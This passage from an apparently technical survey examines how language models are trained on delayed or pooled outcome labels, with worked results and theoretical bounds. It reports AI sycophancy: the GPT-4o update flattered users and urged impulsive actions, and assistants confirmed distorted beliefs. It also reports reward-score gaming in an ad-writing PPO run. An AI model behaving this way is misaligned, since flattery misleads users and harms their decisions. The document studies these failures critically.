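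*ProbePO* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial answer. Its method measures the value of a partial solution directly by freezing the text at a chosen point, letting the model finish the solution several times, and checking the answers. The fraction of correct answers estimates the chance of success from that point, and the difference between the estimates at two successive points is the credit for the text between them. With $M$ continuations, the standard error of each estimate is at most $0.5/\sqrt{M}$, so 25 continuations keep it within 0.1. To save computation, the method measures only a few points where the model was uncertain how to continue.

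On three models, ProbePO raised average accuracy over six mathematics tests by 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points compared with GRPO, and it remained ahead when both had the same training time. Little of this gain depends on inferring the parts of a reward from its total, because a program can obtain a new label for any point in the solution, as often as the budget allows.

### Within one conversation

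Nobody can rewind a conversation with a person to the tenth minute and try a different reply. In *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) used 1,656 recorded video conversations between people, averaging 31 minutes. After each conversation, the participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. The researchers designed a method, GELI, to turn this single rating into a reward for each turn and then train a chatbot on those rewards.

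They first compared three ways of splitting the rating, all based on a small language model that reads the text. Predicting the average rating for every conversation gives a mean squared error of 245.5. Randomized return decomposition, with samples of 32 turns, reduced the error to 172.2. RUDDER's error was 285.7, worse than predicting the average. Uniform redistribution (IRCR) had an error of 394.0, although its rescaled rewards aren't designed to add up to the rating.

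Randomized return decomposition therefore learned something about which conversations went well. To test whether it had also learned which turns went well, Lee and colleagues used a classifier on the video to judge whether the listener's face looked positive after each turn. Turns that drew a positive expression should on average have a higher reward than the others, and human readers who saw only the text did rate them higher. But the decomposed rewards differed by only 0.007 between the two groups. They hardly varied, and often stayed close to the mean.

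The variance penalty of the randomized loss pushes rewards together in this way, but it is probably not the main cause here. Samples of 160 turns weaken the penalty considerably, and the difference was still only 0.008. A more likely cause is that there were fewer than 1,700 ratings, and together they contain too little information about single turns.

GELI adds a second loss to fix this. The rewards for the turns are still trained to add up to the rating, but each is also trained to predict 1 if the listener's face looked positive and 0 if it didn't. The faces are needed only during training, since the finished reward model reads only text. With the second loss, the difference between the two groups of turns rose to 0.063, while the error in predicting the rating stayed almost as low as before, at 176.9.

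Lee and colleagues then trained LLaMA-2 with PPO on the various rewards and asked crowd workers which replies met each of eight criteria. Four of the criteria are listed below, with the percentage of replies that met each.

| Reward used in training | Positive | Would use again | Specific | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LLaMA-2) | 26.7 | 28.0 | 77.3 | 80.3 |
| Decomposed rating alone | 16.3 | 11.3 | 68.7 | 69.0 |
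| Facial expression alone | 25.3 | 26.0 | 67.7 | 90.0 |
| Decomposed rating and facial expression | 44.3 | 41.7 | 80.3 | 80.7 |

Training on the decomposed rating alone made the model worse than the original on all eight criteria. The same happened on a second set of dialogues, where the share of replies from a chatbot that people would use again fell from 66% to 30%. With facial expressions added, the model did best on six criteria and about as well as the original on the other two. Facial expressions alone gave mixed results, so the conversation ratings did help once a local signal guided how they were split.

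Each reward was used in only one training run, so chance may have affected the results. Single runs are common in this field. Zhang found evidence of repeated training in only 10 of 42 papers examined in full. Still, the drop is hard to dismiss because it appeared on all eight criteria, on two sets of dialogues.

A developer who wants to reduce harm would have trouble choosing a local signal. A user who has just received praise for a weak business plan probably looks pleased. If the developer used facial expressions or the tone of the user's next message to guide the decomposition, the flattering answers in the invented example might receive the highest rewards.

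A second language model can also score a conversation by acting as a judge. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* that Sotopia-RL (2025) distributes such a judge's ratings over the utterances of a conversation. They consider these ratings too noisy, and their own measurements suggest that judges' ratings also miss many failures. Of the conversations that a judge rated at least 8 out of 10 for reaching the speaker's goal, 36% failed a stricter check of the result.

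That check is part of a benchmark of 180 everyday scenarios in which two language models with different private information have to agree on a plan. In one, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch. Leo should review her slides if she can attend and present in her place if she can't, but only Maya knows whether she can attend. At the end, both models record the agreed plan. A program checks that the records match and satisfy everyone's conditions, and a judge model checks that the conversation supports them. Each scenario has two versions, or worlds, that differ in one private fact, and no plan is correct in both.

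Kang and colleagues use these pairs to assign credit to turns. After each of Leo's turns, the program asks him, outside the conversation, what plan he would record if it ended there. It then checks that plan, and the plan from the other world's conversation, against the conditions of each world. The results determine a potential, a number that describes how promising the current state is:

$$\Phi_t = 0.25 \, m_t + 0.10 \, d_t$$

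Here $m_t$ is 1 if the tentative plan fits its own world and 0 otherwise. The term $d_t$ is 1 if the plan fits its own world and the other world's plan does not, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 if both fit or both fail. It stays at 0 until the private fact has come out in both conversations. The reward for a turn becomes

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$$

with the potential set to zero before the first turn and at the end. Suppose the conversation takes three turns and earns a final reward of 1. After the first turn, Leo wrongly plans to take over ($\Phi_1 = 0$). By the second, Maya has said that she can attend, and his plan is right for this world while the plan from the other world is not ($\Phi_2 = 0.35$). The turns then receive 0, 0.35 and 0.65. The sum is still 1, because every potential is added once and subtracted once.

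The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on 384 conversations and tested it on 240 tasks. The untrained model passed both checks on 49 tasks (20.4%). PPO with the reward at the end reached 60 (25.0%), GRPO 63 (26.3%), and the paired-worlds method 68 (28.3%). If we treat the tasks as independent, a pass rate near 27% has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so the paired-worlds method's advantage of about 2 points over GRPO could easily be chance.

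A control experiment also gives only weak evidence that the right turns received the credit. When Kang and colleagues shuffled the credit among turns at random, the model still passed 26.3% of the tasks, only five fewer tasks than with the method itself. The method also beat PPO and GRPO on two other dialogue tasks, again by a small margin. In a negotiation task with 86 test dialogues, 64.0% ended in agreement, compared with 60.5% for PPO and 36.0% without training.

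This method redistributes a reward without learning a decomposition from returns. Its potential comes from a program that can check an unfinished plan, much as RREDCoT relies on a reference solution. Only GELI's first variant tried to learn a reward for each turn from conversation totals alone.

### From one conversation to many users

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers that appeared between January 2024 and the end of July 2026, 56 of which propose credit assignment methods proper. It sorts them by the unit that receives credit: a token, a segment, a turn or one agent in a team. No method described in its main text assigns credit across separate users. The nearest is PivoARL, which assigns credit across episodes when an agent retries a task. Methods for teams of models also divide one outcome among several actors. For example, M-GRPO compares the results of different team compositions. But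 the members of a team work on one task, and a researcher can set them the same task again. Zhang calls credit assignment largely unsolved where rewards are uncertain, subjective or "delayed indefinitely", and gives the example of a personal assistant's effect on user satisfaction.

The labels in the experiments above differ from a population survey in how much they cover and in how a researcher would get another one:

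| Setting | Actions that share one label | How to get another label |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Tokens of one response, typically about 500 | Let the reward model score another response |
| RREDCoT | Up to 25,000 tokens of one attempt, grouped into segments | Let the model attempt the problem again |
| GELI | All turns of a conversation of about half an hour | Record and survey another pair of people |
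| Paired worlds | One model's turns in one conversation | Let the two models talk again |
| Invented month of chat | 30 million responses | Wait for the next monthly survey |

In most of these settings, the model was already learning from the undivided score. GRPO alone raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 69.2% to 85.0%, and RREDCoT's redistribution added 5.8 points. In the paired worlds, PPO alone gained 4.6 points and redistribution added 3.3 more. Training without redistribution works in these settings because different attempts get different scores, so the model can learn to favor the better attempts even if every token in an attempt gets the same credit. A month of chat has only one score, so equal credit would give the developer no reason to prefer any response to another, and redistribution would have to supply the whole learning signal.

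The labels also arrive quickly. RREDCoT's main run had 500 updates, each based on newly scored attempts. A developer who runs one survey a month would need more than 41 years to collect even one label per update. Speed also keeps the labels relevant to the model in training. ProbePO's continuations come from the current policy, so they show what that policy would do next. A March survey may describe the effects of answers from a model that the developer replaced in February.

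Each label in these experiments also belongs to one known sequence. When an attempt at a mathematics problem fails, the error is somewhere in the model's text, since the problem and the checker are the same for every attempt. A conversation rating is harder to attribute to the text, because the participant may have been in a bad mood before the conversation began. A survey of a million users also reflects everything else that happened to them that month, including their use of other products.

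Being able to sample again matters most, because it lets researchers test the effect of a change instead of inferring it. ProbePO freezes a partial solution and finishes it many times to estimate how much a passage changed the chance of success, which is close to a difference reward. The paired worlds go further by changing a single fact while keeping the public setting the same. GELI could do neither, and its split based on ratings alone failed. For the assistant, the equivalent experiment would return all users to their condition on 1 March, change some of the answers, and run the month again. A developer can only approximate this by giving different answers to different groups of users at the same time and measuring each group separately, and each group's result would still take a month or more.

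## What has been measured or trained on across many users?

Companies have trained language models on the behaviour of very many people, but in the cases described here they could match each outcome to a particular response. Researchers have also measured loneliness, emotional dependence and distorted beliefs among users of chat assistants, but did not use those measurements to train a model.

### Conversations that continue

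Chai Research runs an app with millions of daily users, who chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company made its chatbot more engaging. Paying people to compare responses would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers took their labels from the app's logs, which showed how many messages the user sent after each response and whether the user pressed a button to get a different one.

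The simplest label is 1 if the user sent at least $K$ more messages and 0 otherwise. In a conversation with $N$ responses, the label of response number $i$ is

$$\ell_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \le N-K \\ 0 & \text{if } i > N-K \end{cases}$$

With $K = 2$, the responses in a six-response conversation get the labels 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. In any conversation with $N > K$ responses, the labels add up to $N-K$, so the rule redistributes the conversation's length over its responses, apart from the constant $K$. Irvine and colleagues wrote this rule by hand and assumed that the last $K$ responses were to blame for the conversation ending, whereas RUDDER or randomized return decomposition would have to learn from many conversations which responses kept people talking.

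That assumption must often be wrong, since people also stop chatting for unrelated reasons, such as their bus arriving. The labels are still useful because, over millions of responses, such accidents should affect good and bad responses about equally. Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model, a small version of the language model GPT-2, to predict the label from the response and the conversation before it. The model can thus learn which kinds of response tend to come last. Its output is a probability, so it can rate two responses differently even if both were labelled 1. The researchers tried values of $K$ from 1 to 8 and found that 2 worked best.

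The chatbot, a model with 6 billion parameters, wrote four responses to every message, and the user saw only the one with the highest score. Irvine and colleagues did not train the chatbot itself on these scores, but they describe selecting responses this way as a first step towards reinforcement learning.

Each test gave one random group of users the chatbot with a reward model and another group the chatbot without one. As the reward model's training set grew from 62,000 to 24 million labelled responses, each tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. The largest set lengthened conversations by about 50%. The paper's abstract reports a maximum gain of 70%, but the highest figure in its text is 54%, from a test that also replaced the chatbot with a version trained on other data.

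The company cared more about retention, the share of new users who still use the app after a given number of days. In a 30-day test with at least 10,000 new users per group, Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models with no reward model:

| What the reward model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
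| The user doesn't ask for a different response | +3.6% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

The label that increased conversation length the most improved retention the least. If the researchers had judged the three models by conversation length, which they could measure within twelve hours, they would have chosen the worst one for retention, their real goal. They used retention only to compare the finished systems. Each group produced one retention figure per day, which was enough to choose between three reward models but gave no information about individual responses.

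Average length was also hard to measure. Of 531,044 conversations on one day in October 2022, half ended within ten messages, while 0.1% ran to more than 5,000. A few extreme users can dominate such an average, and a larger sample doesn't reliably stabilize it. Irvine and colleagues therefore counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. A developer measuring harm can't easily exclude long conversations, because the heaviest users may be the ones who are harmed.

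Longer conversations and higher retention are commercial successes rather than harms, but the same method could in principle penalise a harmful outcome. The method needs an outcome that happens at a clear moment, such as the end of a conversation, so that someone can write a plausible rule about the responses just before it. Reliance on an assistant may have no such moment. If a user relies on it slightly more by the end of March, there is no obvious reason to blame the last two answers of the month.

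### One text shown to thousands of people

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook, trained a language model to write ad texts that attract more clicks. Meta offers the model to advertisers to rewrite their texts. The training made use of the fact that an advertiser shows one text to thousands of people, whereas a chat assistant seldom gives the same answer twice.

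Their label is the click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of views. It depends on more than the text, since an advert for a restaurant may attract more clicks than one for a law firm whatever it says. But many advertisers had tried several texts in an otherwise identical advert. From these cases, Jiang and colleagues built about 7 million pairs of texts, each with at least 2,000 views, and marked the text with the higher click rate as the better one. A reward model $r$ then learned to predict the better text $y_1$ of each pair, using a standard formula for comparisons:

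$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

The researchers also tried to predict click rates directly, but the resulting model was worse at ranking similar texts.

On new pairs, the reward model picked the better text about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise in the labels is probably part of the reason accuracy wasn't higher. If a text's true click rate is 3%, the rate measured over 2,000 views has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, and chance alone typically makes two equally good texts differ by about half a point. Some texts had many more views, but some of the other pairs must be in the wrong order. The order may also be wrong because Meta's software automatically favours the variation that attracts more clicks, so two texts in the same advert didn't necessarily reach similar people.

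Jiang and colleagues then trained the language model with PPO, with penalties for long texts and for moving too far from the original model. After a certain number of steps, the scores kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant, so the researchers stopped at an earlier version.

The field test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and included 34,849 advertisers in the United States. A random half could use the new model, and the rest had the model it was trained from, which had only learned to imitate good examples. Click rates were 6.7% higher with the new model, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The reported standard error gives a 95% confidence interval for this increase from just under 1% to about 13%. The model therefore probably helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more variations of their texts.

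A reward model that is right only 57% of the time can still improve a language model, at least if the reward model is trained on millions of pairs. PPO adjusts the language model over many texts, so the score only needs to be better than chance on average.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, did something similar for product titles on an Alibaba shopping platform, with better control over who saw what. They generated five titles for each of 200,000 products and showed shoppers these and the original, human-written title with equal probability for two weeks. The test produced 500,000 pairs in which a generated title had a higher click rate than the original. They trained the language model on these pairs without a separate reward model.

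In a preliminary experiment, Chen and colleagues found that models ranked new pairs more accurately when trained on products with more views. Accuracy was 52.3% for products with at most 100 views, 54.9% for those with 100 to 500, and 57.6% for those with more than 500. To find out which pairs to trust, they ran the whole title test twice in parallel, on different shoppers. They gave a pair full weight if the same title won both times and half weight otherwise. They also gave more weight to pairs with a larger difference in clicks.

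In a new two-week test on a million other products, the trained model's titles beat the human-written ones on 60.2% of products and raised the overall click rate by 4.76%. When the company used the method on all its traffic, the increase was 1.11%.

In both advertising systems, one label describes the behaviour of many people, as a survey average would. But those people all saw the same text, so nobody has to work out which of several texts caused the result. Clicks are also quick and frequent. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to use purchases, which are what advertisers want, but purchases were too rare to give a usable signal.

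### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began restoring the earlier version four days later.

The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after a response. It also changed how memory and recent data were used. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. Since the company changed several things at once, it's unclear from its account how much of the problem came from the buttons.

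Before the release, evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. Employees had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the evaluations required for a release measured it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, while users in a small A/B test appeared to like the new version. OpenAI gave the A/B test more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

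The A/B test had much the same weakness as the new training signal. OpenAI says such tests rely on measures including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct comparisons of two responses, and patterns of use. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their approval produces more flattery, and a test that measures approval shows an improvement. Testing more users would only have made that result more precise. In its first statement on the incident, quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

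The account is evidence that a large developer trained on immediate approval, got behaviour it considered harmful, and didn't detect the problem with its usual tests. It doesn't count the flattering responses or measure what happened to the people who received them, so it doesn't show that users became more dependent or made worse decisions. The company also didn't have to identify which responses caused the problem, since it could withdraw the whole version.

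### A four-week trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three forms of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and to one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or freely chosen). They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (excessive or compulsive) use.

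The differences between the assigned groups were small. Compared with text, the engaging voice lowered emotional dependence by 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the neutral voice by 0.07. On a scale from 1 to 4, loneliness was 0.03 to 0.04 lower with a voice than with text. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than freely chosen ones (by 0.03) but less dependent (by 0.06).

These figures compare people who used the chatbot for the same length of time, but the form of the chatbot affected how long people used it, from an average of 4.35 minutes a day for text to 6.16 for the engaging voice. Five minutes a day was therefore relatively light use in the engaging voice group and relatively heavy use in the text group. Random assignment makes the whole groups comparable, but it doesn't guarantee that people with the same usage in different groups are alike.

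Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so these are correlations, and loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more. The trial therefore doesn't show whether lengthening conversations, as Chai did, would make users lonelier.

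The study also had no group without a chatbot. On average, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. They also warn that four weeks may be too short to capture long-term effects.

Unlike a survey average, this trial's data allow each person's questionnaire to be matched to that person's messages, which is useful for return decomposition. The 981 participants exchanged over 300,000 messages with the chatbot, or about 300 each, so the data form 981 bags of messages with one set of labels per bag. Fang and colleagues did not try to split the scores among the messages. A split based on the questionnaires alone would have less to learn from than in GELI, where that approach failed with 1,656 conversation ratings.

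The labels also depend strongly on the participant. Loneliness at the start was by far the best predictor of loneliness at the end, with a regression coefficient of 0.88. The coefficient for emotional dependence was 0.76, although dependence was first measured only after a week of use. Most of what a final questionnaire measures was therefore already present early on, and a method that ignored this would attribute it to the chatbot's messages.

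### Ratings of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for harm in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call someone disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, or their value judgements or actions don't fit their own values.

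A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the study mainly rates the potential for disempowerment. One language model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. On the scale for distorting reality, a conversation is rated mild if the assistant fails to correct a wrong statistic and severe if it confirms a delusion.

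Severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds of severe potential, concerning values and actions, were rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use.

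The raters also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message the assistant had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (roughly 270). The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret following advice never return to say so.

Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose test on a four-level scale. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The study also has no comparison group. In the most common pattern of reality distortion, users actively sought confirmation and built on it, so some of them might have held the same beliefs without an assistant.

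For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues analysed single conversations rather than following people over time. They argue that instances that look harmless separately may still compound, because someone who acts on a distorted belief ends up in circumstances that reflect it. They can't test this with their data, since a user who received one mildly flattering answer a day for a year would appear, if at all, as 365 unconnected mild cases.

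In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. This result, from a different company's product, fits OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o incident. Both results come from users who chose to give feedback, who may differ from other users. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses, but it sometimes preferred the response with more potential for disempowerment.

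### Linked and unlinked outcomes

The following table compares the labels in these cases with the monthly survey in the invented example.

| Label | What one label covers | Delay | Link to particular responses | Did anyone train a model on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai: user continues or asks for a different response | One response | Until the user's next actions | Yes | Yes, a reward model that selects responses |
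| Chai: retention | One group of users with the same version | Up to 30 days | Only to the version | No |
| Meta: click rate | One text with at least 2,000 views | Until enough people have seen it | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba: click rate | One title and all its views | Two weeks | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT: thumbs up or down | One response | Until the user presses the button | Yes | Yes, with other signals |
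| MIT and OpenAI: questionnaires | One person's four weeks, about 300 messages | Four weeks | To the person's messages as a whole | No |
| Claude: rating of disempowerment | One conversation | None, once the conversation has ended | To the conversation | No |
| Invented survey | 30 million responses | Up to a month | No | – |

Every label that companies trained on applies to a single response or text. These labels are available within minutes or weeks and record approval, clicks or continued use. The measurements closest to harm either cover more than one response or, like the ratings of Claude, describe a conversation without measuring its later effect.

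Delay alone doesn't prevent training. Alibaba's labels took two weeks to collect, but each still belonged to one title. The link between a label and what it measures matters more, and whether that link exists often depends on how someone collects the data. Suppose the developer in the invented example surveys 10,000 of its million users at the end of the month. If it stores each answer with that user's conversations, it has 10,000 labels, each covering 30 responses. If it keeps only the average of the same answers, it has one label for 30 million responses.

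Some outcomes are harder to link to conversations. A national survey might record rising loneliness but not which assistant people use. If a developer promised anonymity to get honest answers about dependence, it couldn't match those answers to conversations. Other harms exist only in a group. If an assistant gave a million people the same advice and their opinions became more alike, no single person's questionnaire would show the loss of variety.

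Chai's retention figures and the early reactions to the GPT-4o update fall between these cases because each was linked to one version of a system. That link was enough for Chai to choose a reward model and for OpenAI to withdraw the update. Neither company tried to trace the result to particular responses.

None of the work described here trains a language model on a harm known only for a population as a whole, and the main text of Zhang's survey describes no method for doing so. A developer could have built such a method without publishing it. The advertising systems come closest, because they learn from the pooled behaviour of thousands of people. But they had hundreds of thousands or millions of comparisons between known texts, and they trained on clicks, which the companies wanted more of.

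## How many aggregate labels would be needed?

A learner can manage with one label per episode if episodes have a few dozen steps, and the number of labels it needs grows polynomially with episode length. Averages over a whole population are much less informative. To detect a common trait that makes responses slightly more harmful, a developer might need about 160,000 such averages, or many millions if the averages also fluctuate for other reasons.

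### Learning while acting

In the setting of Efroni and colleagues, there are $S$ states, $A$ actions in each state and $H$ steps in an episode. Every step earns a reward between 0 and 1, but the learner sees only the sum. Suppose it already knows how actions change the state and lacks only the rewards. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, its regret after $n$ episodes is then at most

$$SAH\sqrt{n}$$

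Dividing the regret by $n$ gives an average loss per episode of $SAH/\sqrt{n}$, so reducing that loss to $\varepsilon$ takes about $(SAH/\varepsilon)^2$ episodes. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and an acceptable loss of 1 (out of a maximum return of 10), that comes to 40,000 episodes. A learner that sees the reward of every step can achieve a regret of about $H\sqrt{SAn}$, so it needs only 2,000 episodes to reach the same loss.

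The algorithm behind the first bound has to solve an optimisation problem that is intractable in general, so Efroni and colleagues also analyse a practical version. It adds random noise to its estimated rewards so that it keeps trying actions whose rewards are still uncertain. When this version must also learn how actions change the state, its regret bound rises to $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{n}$, which gives 80 million episodes in the small example. It is an open question whether a better algorithm could need fewer episodes.

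A developer could also skip estimating rewards and make every action in a good episode more likely. Efroni and colleagues point out that the number of episodes this takes can grow exponentially with $H$ when good behaviour is hard to find by chance.

Some harms are a matter of yes or no. For example, at the end of a month a user either meets a threshold for dependence or doesn't. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study episodes that end with one binary label. They describe an episode $\tau$ by a list of $d$ numbers, $\phi(\tau)$, which might record the action taken in each state at each step. They assume that the probability of success follows a logistic curve:

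$$P(y = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot \phi(\tau)}}$$

The learner knows the features $\phi$ and an upper limit on the size of the weights $w$, but not the weights. Its regret again grows with $\sqrt{n}$, and one term of the bound is $\sqrt{\kappa}\, d^{3.5} \sqrt{n}$. Here $\kappa$ is the inverse of the curve's slope at the flattest point the assumptions allow. The inverse slope is 4 at a probability of 50% and about 101 at 1%. The number of episodes implied by this term is proportional to $\kappa d^7$, so the guarantee is weaker for rare outcomes, and doubling the number of features $d$ multiplies the implied number of episodes by 128. These are upper limits, and the true requirement may be far lower.

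### Stored episodes and coverage

A developer with a year of chat logs has to learn from responses that earlier versions of the assistant gave. This is called offline reinforcement learning. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) analyses what amounts to least-squares decomposition in this setting. The procedure fits step rewards on one half of the stored episodes, uses them to fill in the missing rewards in the other half, and passes that second half to any offline algorithm that needs a reward at every step.

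They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and assume that the true reward function belongs to a known set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidates. With high probability, the fitted rewards then predict the expected return of any policy with an error of at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log|\mathcal{R}|}{n}}$$

where $C$ measures coverage. To calculate $C$, we take every action in every state and divide how often the new policy takes it by how often the old policy did. $C$ is the largest of these ratios. If the old assistant flattered in one answer out of ten and the new one never does, plain answers rise from 90% to 100%, a ratio of only 1.1. If the new assistant always answers in a way that the old one chose once in a thousand times, the ratio is 1,000 and the bound requires 1,000 times as many labels. If the old assistant never answered in that way, there is no guarantee at all.

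Jia and colleagues prove that learning from whole-episode labels requires the data to cover single steps, not whole episodes as researchers had worried. Coverage is measured by the largest ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's. Suppose an episode has 30 steps with two possible actions at each, the old policy chose by flipping a coin, and the new policy always takes the first action. The largest ratio is 2 for a single step, but $2^{30}$, or about a billion, for the complete sequence.

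The proof relies on an inequality that links errors under the two policies. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) uses a version of it. If the fitted returns have a root-mean-square error of $e$ on the old episodes, the average error under the new policy is at most $\sqrt{HC}\, e$. In the example, errors can grow by a factor of at most 7.7, whereas an argument based on complete sequences would allow a factor of 32,768.

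Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome labels are no harder to learn from than step labels, up to polynomial factors in $H$. They suspect that any gap seen in practice comes from the algorithms. But these factors can be large. For 30 steps, a coverage of 2 and an error of 0.1, their bound requires about 5.4 million episodes, before multiplying by the logarithm. The simple procedure also needs coverage of every policy the offline algorithm might choose. Pessimistic algorithms, which assume low returns where data are scarce, need coverage only of the policy they are compared with.

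Coverage of single steps loses its advantage for language models if the state is all the text so far. The last state then identifies the entire episode, so covering single steps is the same as covering complete sequences. The advantage remains only if different histories can lead to the same state, as different openings can lead to the same chess position. Ren and Xie mention less strict notions of coverage, which compare the old and new data only through the functions that the learner considers. A developer could use these if a few properties of a response determined its reward.

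### Learners that collect their own episodes

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) let the learner choose which episodes to try. They replace coverage with coverability, which measures how well a single dataset could cover all the policies under consideration. With returns between 0 and 1, their algorithm needs about $C_{\text{cov}}\, d H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $d$ measures the complexity of the functions it fits. That is roughly $H$ times as many as a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards.

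Chen and colleagues' algorithm fits the step rewards and the estimates of long-term value together. They show that fitting the rewards separately can fail permanently, because a wrong reward model may keep the learner away from the episodes that would correct it. This is a worst case, but RUDDER and randomized return decomposition also fit their reward models separately. In a chat assistant, a reward model might wrongly attribute users' loneliness to a certain kind of advice. Training would then remove that advice, so later surveys would contain no evidence that it was harmless.

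They also construct a problem with two-step episodes in which learning is much harder when only the sum of the two rewards is visible. The reward of each step is a weighted sum of $d$ features, passed through a fixed curve. A learner that sees both rewards needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, but one that sees only their sum needs a number that grows exponentially with $d$, even for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

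Chen and colleagues prove this by showing that the problem is as hard as a known one, in which a learner searches for an unknown direction in $d$-dimensional space. A guess gets no reward unless it already points roughly the right way, and when $d$ is large, almost no random guess does. This is compatible with Jia and colleagues' result. With step rewards, the problem is easy because of the shape of the reward functions rather than good data coverage, and summing the rewards hides that shape.

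### The price of a longer episode

Ren and Xie determine how the number of labels depends on the length of an episode when the learner has only stored data. Each step reward lies between 0 and 1, and the label lies between 0 and $H$ and is correct on average. Their algorithm fits step rewards to the labels, together with a value function that errs on the low side where the data leave room for doubt. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's return, it needs about

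$$n \approx \frac{H^4 C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. The guarantee assumes independent episodes, good coverage of the best policy, and candidate functions that include the true rewards and can represent the values they lead to. (If the return is a product of step results instead of a sum, the requirement can grow as $2^H$.)

Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can do better in general, since some problems require on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ labels even when $C$ is at most 2. An earlier lower bound for learners that see the reward at every step is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of $H$ to the information lost when one label replaces $H$ rewards.

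If we measure $\varepsilon$ as a fraction of the maximum return, $H$, the number of episodes needed grows as $H^2$. For 30 steps, a coverage of 2 and an error of 10% of the maximum, the formula gives 180,000 episodes. This is far below the bound of Jia and colleagues, which also covers cases where a single step contributes the entire return. If an episode is a month of 30 million responses instead of one user's 30 responses, $H$ is a million times larger, so the number of episodes needed is a trillion times larger.

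Ren and Xie prove their lower bound using a simple problem in which the state is just the step number. At each step, one of two actions has an average reward that is higher by a small amount $\Delta$, and knowing the better action at one step doesn't help identify the better action at another. The old policy chose each action with probability 1/2. The label is always 0 or $H$, and better actions only make $H$ more likely.

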